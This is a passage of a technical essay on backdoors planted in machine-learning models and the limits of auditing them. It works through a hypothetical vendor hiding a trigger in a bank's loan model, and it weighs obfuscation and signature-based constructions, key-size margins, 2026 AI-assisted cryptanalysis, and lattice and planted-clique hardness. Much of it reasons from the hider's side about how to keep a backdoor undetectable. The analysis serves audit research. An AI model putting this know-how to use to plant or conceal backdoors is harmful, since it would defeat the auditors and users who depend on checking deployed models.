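The practical argument is convincing for filters that screen every prompt as it arrives. The argument about training a replacement seems weaker, because training a model takes vastly more computation than running it. Suppose a model performs 2 × 10^12 operations per token. A 1,000-token answer then takes 2 × 10^15 operations, and a training run of 10^27 operations takes as much computation as 500 billion such answers. An auditor with far too little computing power to train a replacement could still match the model's effort on a million selected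 answers. That would take 2 × 10^21 operations, which Colossus 2 could perform in about a second at its theoretical peak.

The worry about aligning the filter is more serious, because an auditor who uses one powerful AI system to check another has to trust the system doing the checking. However, a filter can run for as many steps as the model without having the same abilities. It could be an older model whose behaviour the auditor knows well, or an ordinary program that uses those steps for a narrow search.

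Ball and colleagues conclude that resources invested in safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability". Their main theorem supports a narrower claim about the time spent on each prompt, and only up to the unknown exponent α. It gives no reason to think that a developer's safety research must require as many resources as its training runs. A fast filter may miss what a slow one would catch, so it makes sense for an auditor to recheck a sample of prompts with as much computation as the model used.

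### When the hider cannot pay

The hiding methods discussed so far take a practical amount of computation. Other theorems rule out every polynomial-time auditor, even one with the full description of the model, but they require the hider to use indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). iO scrambles a program so that it behaves as before while its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. Formally, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart. To succeed, an auditor would have to tell such versions apart.

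*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if iO and one-way functions exist, a hider can conceal a backdoor in a neural network from any efficient white-box auditor, whatever training method the hider used. This result is much broader than the white-box theorems of 2022. It also guarantees that nobody can learn to make new triggers by studying old ones.

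The theorem compares the tampered model with an honest one that has gone through the same obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a company might obfuscate a model to protect its trade secrets or training data. If honest companies don't obfuscate their models, an auditor can tell tampered models from honest ones by checking for obfuscation. A bank could refuse to accept an obfuscated model, and the theorem would then offer Snoogle no protection.

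Christiano and colleagues use the same two assumptions for a different task. As in their relearning result, the auditor has the model's full description and one input, and must say whether the input is a trigger. The hider has to prepare for a trigger chosen at random, which makes the auditor's task easier than if the hider could choose it. Christiano and colleagues prove that if models can be arbitrary programs of polynomial size, no polynomial-time auditor does noticeably better than guessing.

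An auditor with unlimited computation would almost always succeed at this task. Christiano and colleagues show that such an auditor fails with probability at most 15·d·f, where f is the fraction of inputs that the hider has changed and d is the family's VC dimension, a measure of how varied its models can be. For models with 128 input bits and descriptions of 2^30 bits, d is at most 2^30. If the hider has changed one input, f is 2^−128 and the auditor fails with probability below 2^−94. The model therefore contains enough information for the auditor to succeed, and the hider is protected only by the amount of computation needed to extract it. Christiano and colleagues also note that an auditor who had seen the secret used to build the model could find the trigger easily.

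In all these theorems, "efficient" means polynomial-time for both the hider and the auditor. A hider whose work grew as n^10 would count as efficient, although at n = 1,024 the work would occupy all the world's AI chips for about five months. To apply the theorems to a real model, someone has to work out how much computation obfuscation requires.

Obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, according to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a report on an interview with the Machina iO team at the Ethereum Foundation. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, and a plain list of its outputs would hide its inner workings perfectly. For a single output bit, that list would fit in two bytes, while the obfuscated file is about 25 billion times larger.

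The computation required would grow quickly for larger programs. In mid-2025, Sora and Enrico wrote in *MachinaIO*, the team's project proposal, that their software could handle only a few input bits. To satisfy the security proof, some of its parameters would have to grow roughly as 2^L for a program with L input bits. The team planned to ignore this requirement until it built a production application, reasoning that smaller parameters don't automatically allow an attack. If the bank's loan form takes 200 bits, such a parameter would be about 2^196 times larger than for a 4-bit circuit. A hider who used smaller parameters would be relying on the absence of known attacks and would lack the guarantee that the audit theorem needs.

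*Machina iO*, a roadmap that the Ethereum Foundation's PSE programme wrote for its own project, scheduled the first obfuscation of a program with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026. It described this as the first practical iO beyond lookup-table scale. An input of 64 bits would hold only a small part of a loan application.

In an earlier experiment in 2014, researchers obfuscated a program that recognises a single 16-bit string. Obfuscating it took about seven hours on a 32-core machine and produced a 31-gigabyte program, which took about three hours per run. Anyone could find the string by trying all 65,536 inputs, which would take at most about 197,000 machine-hours. An auditor with about 28,000 times the hider's computation could therefore have found the string without attacking the obfuscation. Cryptanalysts later found serious attacks on the mathematical tool that this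 obfuscation relied on.

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposes a faster method, but the version revised in June 2026 still states that iO "remains far from practical". The method speeds up one step, previously a major bottleneck, by an estimated factor of at least 2^118. That step now takes less than 10^−31 percent of the time needed to run the obfuscated program. Since the step must take at least one operation, the whole run must take more than 10^33 operations in the case the paper estimates. All the AI chips in the world would need about 300 years for one run, and a bank using such a model would have to repeat the run for every loan application.

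The new method also needs assumptions that cryptographers have had little time to test, including all-product LWE, which the paper introduces. The hider would need an infeasible amount of computation to get a guarantee that may not last. But a single paper removed a factor of 2^118 from one step, so the computation required could fall quickly. Anyone who cites an obfuscation theorem in an audit claim should give the computation needed by the most efficient known obfuscator for a program of the model's size, with a date, alongside the computation needed by the best known attack.

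## Key sizes and security margins when the hider is free to choose

Hiding costs far less in the black-box result of 2022, which needs no obfuscation. It needs only a digital signature scheme, the tool that lets a browser check a website's identity in well under a millisecond. Its guarantee fits in one sentence:

*Without the secret key, an auditor who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which the tampered and honest models differ.*

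Goldwasser and colleagues also prove non-replicability. Even if the key holder supplies triggering inputs on request, the auditor cannot construct a new one. A bank that bought a hundred doctored loan applications from Snoogle would know that its model contained a backdoor, but it couldn't produce another such application itself.

The security parameter in both guarantees is the length of the signature key, which need not depend on the size of the model. A network with a thousand weights and one with a trillion could both use a 256-bit key. The hider therefore chooses the bits of security directly.

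### The standard sizes

NIST rates keys by security strength, meaning the bits of security against the best known attack on an ordinary computer.

| Strength in bits | RSA modulus | Elliptic-curve key | Hash output | Post-quantum signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (retired) | 1,024 | 160 | 160 | none |
| 112 | 2,048 | 224 | 224 | none |
| 128 | 3,072 | 256 | 256 | ML-DSA-44, SLH-DSA-128 |
| 192 | 7,680 | 384 | 384 | ML-DSA-65, SLH-DSA-192 |
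| 256 | 15,360 | 512 or more | 512 | ML-DSA-87, SLH-DSA-256 |

An elliptic-curve key must have twice as many bits as its security level, because the best known attack takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys. A hash function's output must also be twice as long as the security level if the attacker is looking for any two messages with the same hash. RSA keys are much longer because factoring methods take less than exponential time, so doubling the security level from 128 to 256 bits requires a modulus five times as long.

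The last column comes from the post-quantum standards that NIST published in August 2024. As Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* explains, ML-DSA relies on structured lattices and SLH-DSA on hash functions. The black-box result needs a signature scheme, so it can't use the third standard, ML-KEM, which sets up shared secrets. NIST rates the security of these schemes by comparison. Breaking ML-DSA-87, for example, should be at least as hard as finding an AES-256 key, even with a quantum computer.

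路老闆 (2026), in *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？*, reports that NIST finalised a timetable in October 2026 that discourages RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 and forbids them after 2035. In December NIST said it would bring these dates forward.

The published strengths assume that the attacker has the public key, which is used to check signatures. An auditor who can only query the model doesn't have this key, so the table understates the difficulty for that auditor. The table's figures are right for an auditor who obtains the weights, finds the public key there, and tries to forge a signature.

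Input length does limit the hider's choice. Finding an input on which the models differ amounts to forging a signature, so inputs must be long enough to hold one. At 128 bits of strength, an elliptic-curve signature takes 512 bits, an ML-DSA-44 signature takes 19,360, and the shortest SLH-DSA signature takes nearly 63,000. A 200-bit loan form is too short for any of these, but a prompt of several thousand words can hold all three.

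### What a larger key costs the hider

With the usual settings, checking an RSA signature takes 17 multiplications of numbers as long as the modulus. A 3,072-bit number fills 48 64-bit words, so multiplying two of them takes 48², or 2,304, word multiplications. Reducing the result to 3,072 bits takes about as many again. The whole check takes about 78,000 word multiplications.

The table compares this and other checks with a model that performs 2 × 10^12 operations per token, as in the filtering example. The ML-DSA figures are its designers' timings for optimised code. The SLH-DSA figures assume about 2,100 and 4,500 hash computations of 2,500 instructions each.

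| Signature scheme | Strength | Work in one check | Fraction of one token's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-3,072 | 128 | 78,000 multiplications | 1 in 26 million |
| RSA-15,360 | 256 | 2 million multiplications | 1 in 1 million |
| ML-DSA-44 | 128 | 120,000 cycles | 1 in 17 million |
| ML-DSA-87 | 256 | 280,000 cycles | 1 in 7 million |
| SLH-DSA-128 | 128 | 5 million instructions | 1 in 400,000 |
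| SLH-DSA-256 | 256 | 11 million instructions | 1 in 180,000 |

The units don't match exactly because a 64-bit multiplication takes about 24,000 single-bit logical operations, much more work than one low-precision operation on an AI chip. Measured in single-bit operations, the RSA-3,072 check takes 0.1% as much computation as one token, and the RSA-15,360 check takes about 2%.

Patton and Schwabe (2025) write in *Prepping for post-quantum* that lattice schemes often need no more processor time than elliptic curves, and sometimes less. Their main drawback is that they send more data. Agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM-768 and 64 with a modern elliptic curve.

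For a large model, then, moving from 128 to 256 bits adds almost nothing to the hider's computation and multiplies the auditor's work by 2^128. The relative increase in the hider's computation can be much larger for a small classifier. If the bank's model has a million weights and performs two million operations per application, an ML-DSA-44 check adds 6% to its computation, and an SLH-DSA-128 check more than triples it.

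### How many bits are enough

In the template for restating audit theorems, an auditor who runs for t steps succeeds with probability at most ε = t · 2^(L − b), where b is the number of bits of security and L is the loss in the reduction. L is close to zero here, so b is approximately log2 t + log2(1/ε).

That covers an audit today with today's attacks. If the auditor's budget is now B steps and grows by g bits a year, after Y years it is B · 2^(gY). If cryptanalysts meanwhile improve the best attack by a factor of 2^a, only b − a bits remain. The hider therefore needs

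b ≥ log2 B + gY + a + s,

where s is log2(1/ε), the allowance for a lucky auditor. Everything after log2 B is the security margin that the hider must have on the day of delivery.

The examples below use the growth rate of 1.3 bits a year found earlier for AI chips. An s of 10 limits the auditor's chance to about one in a thousand, and an s of 20 to about one in a million.

| Auditor's yearly budget | Years | log2 B | gY | a | s | Bits needed |
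|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100 chips | 5 | 69 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 | 96 |
| Colossus 2 | 10 | 79 | 13 | 20 | 10 | 122 |
| Machines built for the attack | 15 | 95 | 19.5 | 42 | 20 | 177 |
| Machines built for the attack | 30 | 95 | 25 (capped) | 42 | 20 | 182 |

A strength of 112 bits is enough for the first case and 128 bits is enough for the first two, but the others need 192 bits. The 42-bit allowance is the amount of strength HAWK-512 lost to Anthropic's attack.

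The last row has a cap because 30 years of growth would add 39 bits and bring the budget to 2^134 trials a year, but conventional hardware using all of the world's present electricity could test at most about 2^120 AES keys a year. Ten times as much electricity would add only 3.3 bits. Beyond about 20 years, the length of the period therefore matters much less than the allowance for better attacks. If the auditor's budget is 2^120 trials a year, a 256-bit key leaves 136 bits for better attacks and luck, while a 128-bit key leaves 8.

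For lattice signatures, B should count chip operations instead of key trials.

### Models that auditors keep

The hider must set all these figures before delivery, because anyone who holds a copy of the weights can audit them again later. Encrypted messages carry a similar risk. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the US National Security Agency as warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can.

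Signatures usually avoid this problem. 路老闆 relays NIST's observation that stored ciphertext is exposed to future attacks, whereas a signature that proves identity fails only once somebody can break the algorithm. A website can change its key before then. Snoogle can't change the key in a model that the bank has stored, so it is exposed to future attacks just as the sender of an encrypted message is.

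Y should therefore be how long discovery would still harm the hider, which may be much longer than the time the model is in use. A bank that retires its loan model after five years might still sue ten years later. If the bank has no copy of the model and can only query it through Snoogle's website, the period ends when Snoogle shuts the site down.

### Factoring records and the RSA margin

RSA has the best-documented history of a shrinking margin, because researchers have competed since 1991 to factor a published list of challenge numbers. NIST's guidance estimates the work of factoring a modulus N, in bits, as

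[1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3) − 4.69] / ln 2.

This gives 80 bits of security for a 1,024-bit modulus and 110 for a 2,048-bit one, which NIST rates at 112 bits. The table applies the same calculation to the largest challenge numbers factored by each date.

| Date | Record, in bits of modulus | Estimated work | Margin of RSA-1024 | Margin of RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 512 | 57 bits | 23 | 53 |
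| 2009 | 768 | 70 bits | 10 | 40 |
| 2020 | 829 | 72 bits | 8 | 38 |
| September 2026 | 896 | 75 bits | 5 | 35 |

The 2020 record took 2,700 years of processor-core time, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). It stood for six years, until Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with AI coding agents helping to write and tune the software. The main computation took about two weeks and produced the factors on 3 September 2026. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the computation at 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000. Lu used the same algorithm but made its most expensive stage roughly ten times cheaper, a gain of 3.3 bits from engineering alone.

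The same month, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used Claude to help factor the 896-bit number. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that the factoring took about ten days and thousands of chips, and again used no faster method.

Over 27 years the record rose by 18 bits of work, or about 0.7 bits a year. That is close to the 0.6 bits a year by which chips improve per dollar, as one might expect of projects with modest budgets. A government could be well ahead of the public record. By NIST's formula, factoring a 1,024-bit modulus takes about 80 times as much work as factoring Lu's number. At the same price per unit of work, it would cost about $33 million, ignoring the extra memory. A hider who chose RSA-1024 in 1999 with a margin of 23 bits would now have almost no margin left.

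Quantum attacks could remove the margin without this kind of warning. The largest number that a quantum computer has factored without cheating is 15, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), but Cloudflare expects RSA-2048 to be broken less than three years after quantum computers first beat ordinary ones at factoring. Today's machines have at most a few thousand qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). Jacobs, in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, describes how the theoretical estimate for breaking RSA-2048 fell from 20 million qubits to under a million in 2025. In February 2026 the company Iceberg Quantum lowered it to under 100,000, given certain error rates and speeds, which made a 200-fold reduction in seven years.

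### SIKE

Unlike RSA, whose security margin shrank gradually, SIKE lost its whole margin at once. SIKE was a post-quantum encryption scheme based on maps between elliptic curves, and it had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in July 2022. Their program recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

An hour on one core is roughly 2^43 clock cycles, about 85 bits short of the 128-bit security the smallest version was supposed to offer. Longer keys would hardly have helped, because the attack ran in polynomial time and its running time grew slowly with key length. Breaking the largest version, which aimed at the strength of AES-256, took less than a day, or about 4 bits more work.

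No sensible value of a in the formula would have covered this. The scheme's age might have warned a hider, since the problem behind SIKE dated from 2011, while cryptanalysts have studied RSA since 1977. The allowance for better attacks is therefore meaningful only for problems whose best attacks have improved slowly over a long period, and even then it is a guess.

### What AI-assisted attacks removed in 2026

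AI models have made this allowance harder to estimate. Several results of 2026 come with enough detail to convert them into bits.

| Target | Result | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, HAWK-512, HAWK-1024 | Faster key recovery | 26, 42 and 106 |
| RSA-1024, forging some padded signatures | 1,600 times less work | 11 |
| RSA-1024, factoring many keys | 30 times less work per further key | 5 |
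| AES-128 cut from 10 rounds to 7 | 200 to 800 times faster | 8 to 10 |
| LEA cut from 24 rounds to 13 | From 2^86 steps to under an hour on a desktop | More than 40 |
| SHA-1, Salsa20, Poseidon | Less than 10 times faster | Under 3.3 |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA at standard sizes | New quantum attack slower than older ones | 0 |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports the results for HAWK, the shortened ciphers and the three algorithms below them. Full AES and full LEA (a cipher for small devices) lost no security. The attack on seven-round AES also requires the key holder to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody could carry it out.

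The serious case is HAWK, which human experts had examined for two years before Claude found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Its designers withdrew it within days. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) says the attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising.

HAWK also loses more security at larger key sizes, because the attack lowers the exponent. Anthropic says that users would have to double the key size to restore the old security. A hider who fears an attack of this kind should treat *a* as a fraction of *b*. If a 256-bit scheme lost half its bits, the remaining 128 would still exceed the 102 that the Colossus 2 example requires without its allowance for better attacks, but would fall short of the 140 in the last example.

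The two RSA results come from Google DeepMind, whose AI agents worked with researchers at the University of California, San Diego and the French institute Inria. Signers normally add fixed data, called padding, to a message to prevent forgeries. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that padding stops helping when the attacker controls about half or more of the block that the key holder signs. Forging a signature then takes less than a thousandth of the work of factoring the key, so the security of RSA-1024 falls from a nominal 80 bits to at most about 70. The second result lowers the average work per key when factoring many 1,024-bit keys. An auditor could use it against a hider who gave each client's model its own 1,024-bit RSA key.

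A related attack from San Diego and Inria applies to "textbook" RSA, which has no padding. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, the attack lowers the work from 2^80 to 2^65 for 1,024-bit keys, from 2^112 to 2^90 for 2,048-bit keys and from 2^128 to 2^105 for 3,072-bit keys, so key length alone doesn't determine strength. But the attack requires the key holder to answer billions of queries. In the loan example, only Snoogle could answer them, one for each doctored application it sold. If it sold a million, an auditor posing as its customers would get at most a million answers, which is at least a thousand times too few.

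The public record of attacks may also be incomplete. On 2 December 2026 the NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. Officials named no algorithms, according to 路老闆. The head of Cloudflare told one system administrator to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, while a former NSA cybersecurity director wrote that RSA was not broken. Until the details come out, a claim that rests on RSA or elliptic curves should include a larger security margin than the published attacks suggest.

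The security of lattice schemes is also uncertain. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* mentions recent non-quantum attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis and take slightly less than exponential time. They are unrelated to the quantum attack in the table.

The black-box guarantee, though, requires only a hash function, so the hider doesn't have to rely on any of these problems. The hash-based scheme SLH-DSA would remain secure even if RSA, elliptic curves and lattices were all broken, and the AI-assisted gains against the hash functions in the table are under 3.3 bits.

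### Nominal and effective key length

The figures so far assume that the hider picked the key at random from all keys of that length. A key's nominal length is its number of bits. Its effective length is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys that the hider's procedure could have produced, given what the auditor knows about that procedure. An auditor can attack the weaker of the signature scheme and the procedure, so b cannot exceed the effective length.

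A much-studied set of 160-bit numbers turned out to have a tiny effective length. The NSA used them as seeds, or starting values, to derive a group of elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000, including the very widely used P-256. The NSA never explained where the seeds came from, and some cryptographers suspected that it had chosen them to produce curves with a secret weakness. Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, describes a rumour that the seeds were hashes of English sentences chosen by Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician who died in 2023. Valsorda offered $12,288 for the sentences, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity.

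In October 2026 an internal Claude model took under half an hour to trace the seeds to lrand48, an ordinary random number generator in the C programming language, started from the computer's clock. No sentences were involved. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes the steps. Claude wrote a program that compared the published seeds with 34 combinations of generators common in the 1990s. In several seeds the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero, as in lrand48's output, and the odds of this happening by chance were 1 in 5,810. For P-256 and the related curves, Claude used the lattice algorithm LLL to reconstruct the generator's internal state from the surviving bits, then ran the generator backwards to its starting time.

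The recovered times fall between May 1997 and April 1998. The generator produced 20-byte candidates until one gave a valid curve. For P-256, that was candidate number 1,842 in a run started on 16 August 1997. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* notes that the method reproduces all 160 bits of each seed.

A year has about 2^25 seconds. Someone who knows the generator and the year, and allows for 4,096 (2^12) candidates from each starting time, has 2^37 possible seeds to search. The nominal length was 160 bits, but the effective length was about 37 bits, so a single modern chip could try every seed in seconds or minutes.

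The seeds were never secret, so this finding did not break any security. It makes a deliberate weakness less likely, because it leaves the NSA little room to have chosen the seeds carefully. But a secret key generated the same way would not have protected against anyone who thought of trying lrand48.

Real keys have failed in this way. A flaw disclosed in 2008 had caused the Debian operating system to generate keys from little more than a process number for nearly two years, leaving about 32,768 possibilities (15 bits) for each type of key. In 2023 thieves emptied cryptocurrency wallets whose keys, up to 256 bits long, came from a 32-bit clock value. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Cryptographic Flaw in Libbitcoin Explorer Cryptocurrency Wallet* (2023) recalled a well-known browser making much the same mistake almost 30 years earlier.

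An audit claim should state the key's length and how the hider generated it. The auditor usually can't check the method, since only the hider saw it used. A short effective length helps only an auditor who guesses that method. For 25 years, ordinary computers could have run the search that explained P-256's seed, but people were trying sentences as its source. Claude could not explain the seed of B-163, another curve in the group. That seed may be truly random, or it may come from a generator nobody has thought of.

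## When the size of the model sets the size of the hard problem

Snoogle can put a 256-bit signature key into a loan model of any size, but in the white-box results of 2022, the size of the hard problem depends on the model. The auditor has all the weights and must decide whether they are purely random or contain a faint pattern. Each neuron's incoming weights form one data point, which in these networks has one dimension per input. If the bank's form has 200 numerical fields, the problem has at most 200 dimensions, and Snoogle cannot add more without changing the form.

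The theorems provide little detail on how the size of the model determines the size of the hard problem. Goldwasser and colleagues allow any auditor whose running time is polynomial in the size of the classifier, but they give no sizes, and neither do the 2026 lecture notes by Choi and Wu.

### What the auditor has to detect

Both results concern networks with one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed during training. Each hidden neuron's list of incoming weights gives the auditor one sample. In an honest model, each of these weights is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution.

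The first result rests on CLWE, a problem introduced in *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020). In the version that matters here, the samples may cluster in thin parallel layers, called Gaussian pancakes, that are perpendicular to a secret direction. The layers are about 1/γ apart and about β/γ thick, so γ sets how densely they are packed and β sets how blurred they are. In every direction perpendicular to the secret one, the data are ordinary Gaussian noise.

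The stripes are easy to see on a scatter plot in two dimensions, but in several hundred dimensions, an auditor who projects the data onto a random direction sees a bell curve, because the projection mixes the layers together. The periodic pattern appears only along directions very close to the secret one, and there are far too many directions to try.

Bruna and colleagues prove that in dimension n, if γ is at least 2√n and γ/β grows only polynomially, an efficient algorithm for telling the two kinds of data apart would give an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems.

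The second result rests on sparse PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. In the sparse version, the task is to tell whether the data vary equally in all directions or slightly more along one secret direction that involves only k of the n coordinates. Theorists believe this is hard because a good detector would also solve the planted clique problem. That problem is to find a group of people who all know each other, hidden in a large network where any other two people know each other with probability one half.

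### Known attacks on CLWE

The problem's difficulty depends on the noise β. If β is zero, the lattice algorithm LLL finds the secret direction in polynomial time, as Bruna and colleagues showed. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, reduced the number of samples needed from about n² to n + 1, so 201 neurons would be enough for the bank's 200 inputs. Their method fails once the noise is as large as 1/n^c for some constant c, which is the range the hardness theorem covers. Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane independently found a similar algorithm that tolerates noise exponentially small in n.

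A second attack measures how much the data vary in each direction, without using the lattice structure. The layers make the variance along the secret direction slightly different from the variance in other directions, but the difference shrinks so fast as γ grows that the attack takes time of order exp(γ²). At the smallest γ the theorem allows, γ² is 4n. Ignoring constants in the exponent, the running time is then e^40, or about 2^58, for n = 10, and about 2^577 for n = 100. This attack matters only if a hider packs the layers more loosely than the theorem requires.

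The third attack applies to secret directions with only a few nonzero coordinates. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, analyse a search through all directions with k nonzero coordinates, each equal to plus or minus the same value. For each candidate, the auditor computes where every sample falls along that direction and checks whether all the samples lie close to evenly spaced layers. The number of candidates is 2^k times the number of ways to choose which k coordinates are nonzero. The search needs few samples, at most on the order of k·log n.

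When the problem has noise and a secret spread over many coordinates, the best approach is to treat it as LWE and use lattice reduction, which replaces the vectors describing a lattice with shorter ones. LLL is a fast but weak method of doing this. A stronger method, BKZ, works on one block of vectors at a time, and its running time grows exponentially with the block size. Gupte and colleagues show how to reduce LWE and CLWE to each other, so an LWE attack also works on CLWE when the secret direction is a scaled vector of whole numbers. They have no such reduction from CLWE to LWE for arbitrary directions.

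### What LWE figures suggest about CLWE

Nobody appears to have published concrete estimates of how many steps it takes to solve CLWE at a given dimension. Many such estimates exist for LWE, mostly from an open-source program called the lattice estimator, which estimates how many steps each known attack would take and reports the smallest number. The best substitute for CLWE estimates is to use these LWE figures, taking care to match the noise. The CLWE parameter β corresponds to the typical LWE error divided by the modulus q, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around.

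*KyFrog* (2025), a proposal for an encryption scheme, reports about 325 bits of security for LWE with n = 1024 and q = 1103, or roughly a third of a bit per dimension. The smallest version of ML-KEM, with 512 dimensions and relatively less noise, is designed to match the strength of AES-128, or about a quarter of a bit per dimension. If CLWE behaves similarly, a hider who wants 128 bits needs a secret spread over 400 to 500 dimensions. The bank's 200 inputs would give 50 to 63 bits, and one H100 at peak speed could perform 2^63 operations in under an hour and a half.

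The proposal describes its figure as heuristic and model-dependent, and the choice of cost model can change such a figure greatly. In *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, Wenger, Saxena and colleagues used a cost model suited to the lattice software they were running. They estimated that one attack on the 512-dimensional version of ML-KEM would take 2^260 operations, more than 100 bits above the scheme's intended strength. Most of the difference comes from the slower method their software uses to find short vectors within each block.

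Small cases are easier to settle, because researchers can run the attacks. Köppl, Zander and colleagues (2025), in *A parameter study for LLL and BKZ*, generated 128 random LWE problems at each of many sizes, with secrets and errors between −2 and 2, and recorded how often LLL found the secret. From their fitted curves, it succeeds half the time at these dimensions:

| Modulus q | Typical error as a share of q | Dimension where LLL succeeds half the time |
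|---|---|---|
| 71 | 1.4% | 27 |
| 401 | 0.25% | 47 |
| 3,329 | 0.03% | 71 |

BKZ with blocks of 56 still solved 28% of the problems with 104 dimensions and q = 401. These experiments all ran on an ordinary server. If an audit claim rests on a problem with fewer than about 100 dimensions, standard software can therefore solve that problem unless the noise is fairly high.

Wenger and colleagues used standard sizes and made the secrets sparse instead. Their most successful attack first partially reduces the lattice, which leaves some coordinates of the secret with little influence on the data. The attack can ignore those coordinates while it guesses the others by brute force. Running on hundreds of machines, it recovered secrets with 11 nonzero coordinates out of 512 in about 28 hours, and with 12 out of 1,024 in about 22 hours. It succeeded on two of ten secrets in the first case and one of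 ten in the second. Real ML-KEM secrets have around 320 nonzero coordinates, so this attack doesn't threaten the standard.

The result matters to an auditor facing a sparse secret because counting the possible supports greatly overstated the work needed to find the secret. There are about 2^74 ways to choose 11 coordinates from 512, and about 2^91 ways to choose 12 from 1,024, but the machines used could have performed at most about 2^64 operations in the guessing stage, even at peak speed. Part of this advantage came from the algebraic structure of these schemes, which CLWE lacks, so the margin for CLWE would be smaller.

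The same experiments show that estimates can be far off in either direction. One pass of BKZ with block size 52 took 67 hours, while one cost model had predicted ten minutes and another 13 hours. For a different attack at 1,024 dimensions, the estimator predicted about 2,700 runs of 0.9 hours each. Each run took 65 hours, but when the attack succeeded, it usually did so on the first run.

Poor random numbers also made a large difference. At 256 dimensions, when the random part of the data came from the C library's standard generator, a machine-learning attack recovered secrets with 90 nonzero coordinates in all five attempts. At 512 dimensions with a better generator, the same attack recovered secrets with up to 9 nonzero coordinates. The effective size of the problem can be smaller than its dimension, just as a key's effective length can be smaller than its nominal length.

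### What the proof guarantees at a given size

The reduction from standard LWE to CLWE supplies a second yardstick, and a much harsher one. Gupte and colleagues need the secret direction to contain more randomness than the LWE secret that it replaces. For a direction with k nonzero coordinates out of n, the condition is that

k · log2(n/k) is much larger than ℓ · log2 q,

where ℓ is the dimension of the LWE problem at the base of the proof. When the secret uses all n coordinates, n takes the place of the left-hand side.

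To inherit the hardness of LWE with ℓ = 512 and q = 3,329, the hider needs well over 6,000 dimensions, although the attacks suggest that about 500 would be enough. This gap is another form of the reduction loss described earlier, because the proof loses dimensions as well as bits. With a million inputs, the secret would have to involve more than about 550 of them to inherit the same hardness.

The number of secret coordinates, k, matters most in the formula because it enters directly, while the number of inputs enters only through a logarithm.

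### Planted clique in numbers

In a random network of n people, cliques of up to about 2·log2 n people occur by chance. An auditor with unlimited time can find any planted clique larger than that, but Zadik and colleagues note that all known polynomial-time methods need a clique of about √n. For n = 100,000, theorists believe that cliques of between about 30 and 300 people are hard to find.

Finding a clique in that range is easier than finding an AES key, because there is an attack that takes n^(O(log n)) steps. The attacker guesses log2 n members of the clique, then lists everyone who knows all of them. An outsider knows log2 n given people with probability 1/n, so the list contains the rest of the clique and, on average, about one outsider. The attacker needs at most n^(log2 n) guesses.

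The O in the exponent hides a constant. If the clique has √n members, a person picked at random belongs to it with probability 1/√n, so the expected number of guesses falls to n^(½·log2 n). A cruder attack that guesses twice as many people could take n^(2·log2 n).

An attacker can also avoid most of the useless guesses by building groups one person at a time and abandoning a group as soon as two members don't know each other. The work is then roughly the number of cliques of all sizes that occur by chance, which the last column estimates.

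| n | n^(½·log2 n) | n^(log2 n) | n^(2·log2 n) | Cliques occurring by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2^50 | 2^99 | 2^199 | about 2^38 |
| 10,000 | 2^88 | 2^177 | 2^353 | about 2^68 |
| 100,000 | 2^138 | 2^276 | 2^552 | about 2^107 |

All four columns grow as n^(O(log n)), but at n = 1,000 they range from a few minutes' work on a single chip to more work than any computer will ever do. Taken literally, the middle formula would put 128-bit security at n = 2,500, but counting cliques puts it near n = 280,000.

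Even the last column overstates the hider's security if the clique is fairly large. Suppose the clique has 100 members among 100,000 people, which is well below √n. The attacker can search a random sample of 28,000 people, which will contain about 28 members of the clique. Chance alone seldom produces a clique of more than 24 in a sample of that size, so the planted one stands out. The sample contains about 2^84 cliques, compared with 2^107 among all 100,000 people, though the attacker may have to repeat the search a few times.

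If these attacks solve the clique problem in 2^84 steps, the theorem cannot guarantee that an auditor needs more than that, and any loss in the reduction lowers the figure further. But the attacks don't examine a neural network, so an actual auditor would still have to attack sparse PCA directly.

### A case with 64 and 128 inputs

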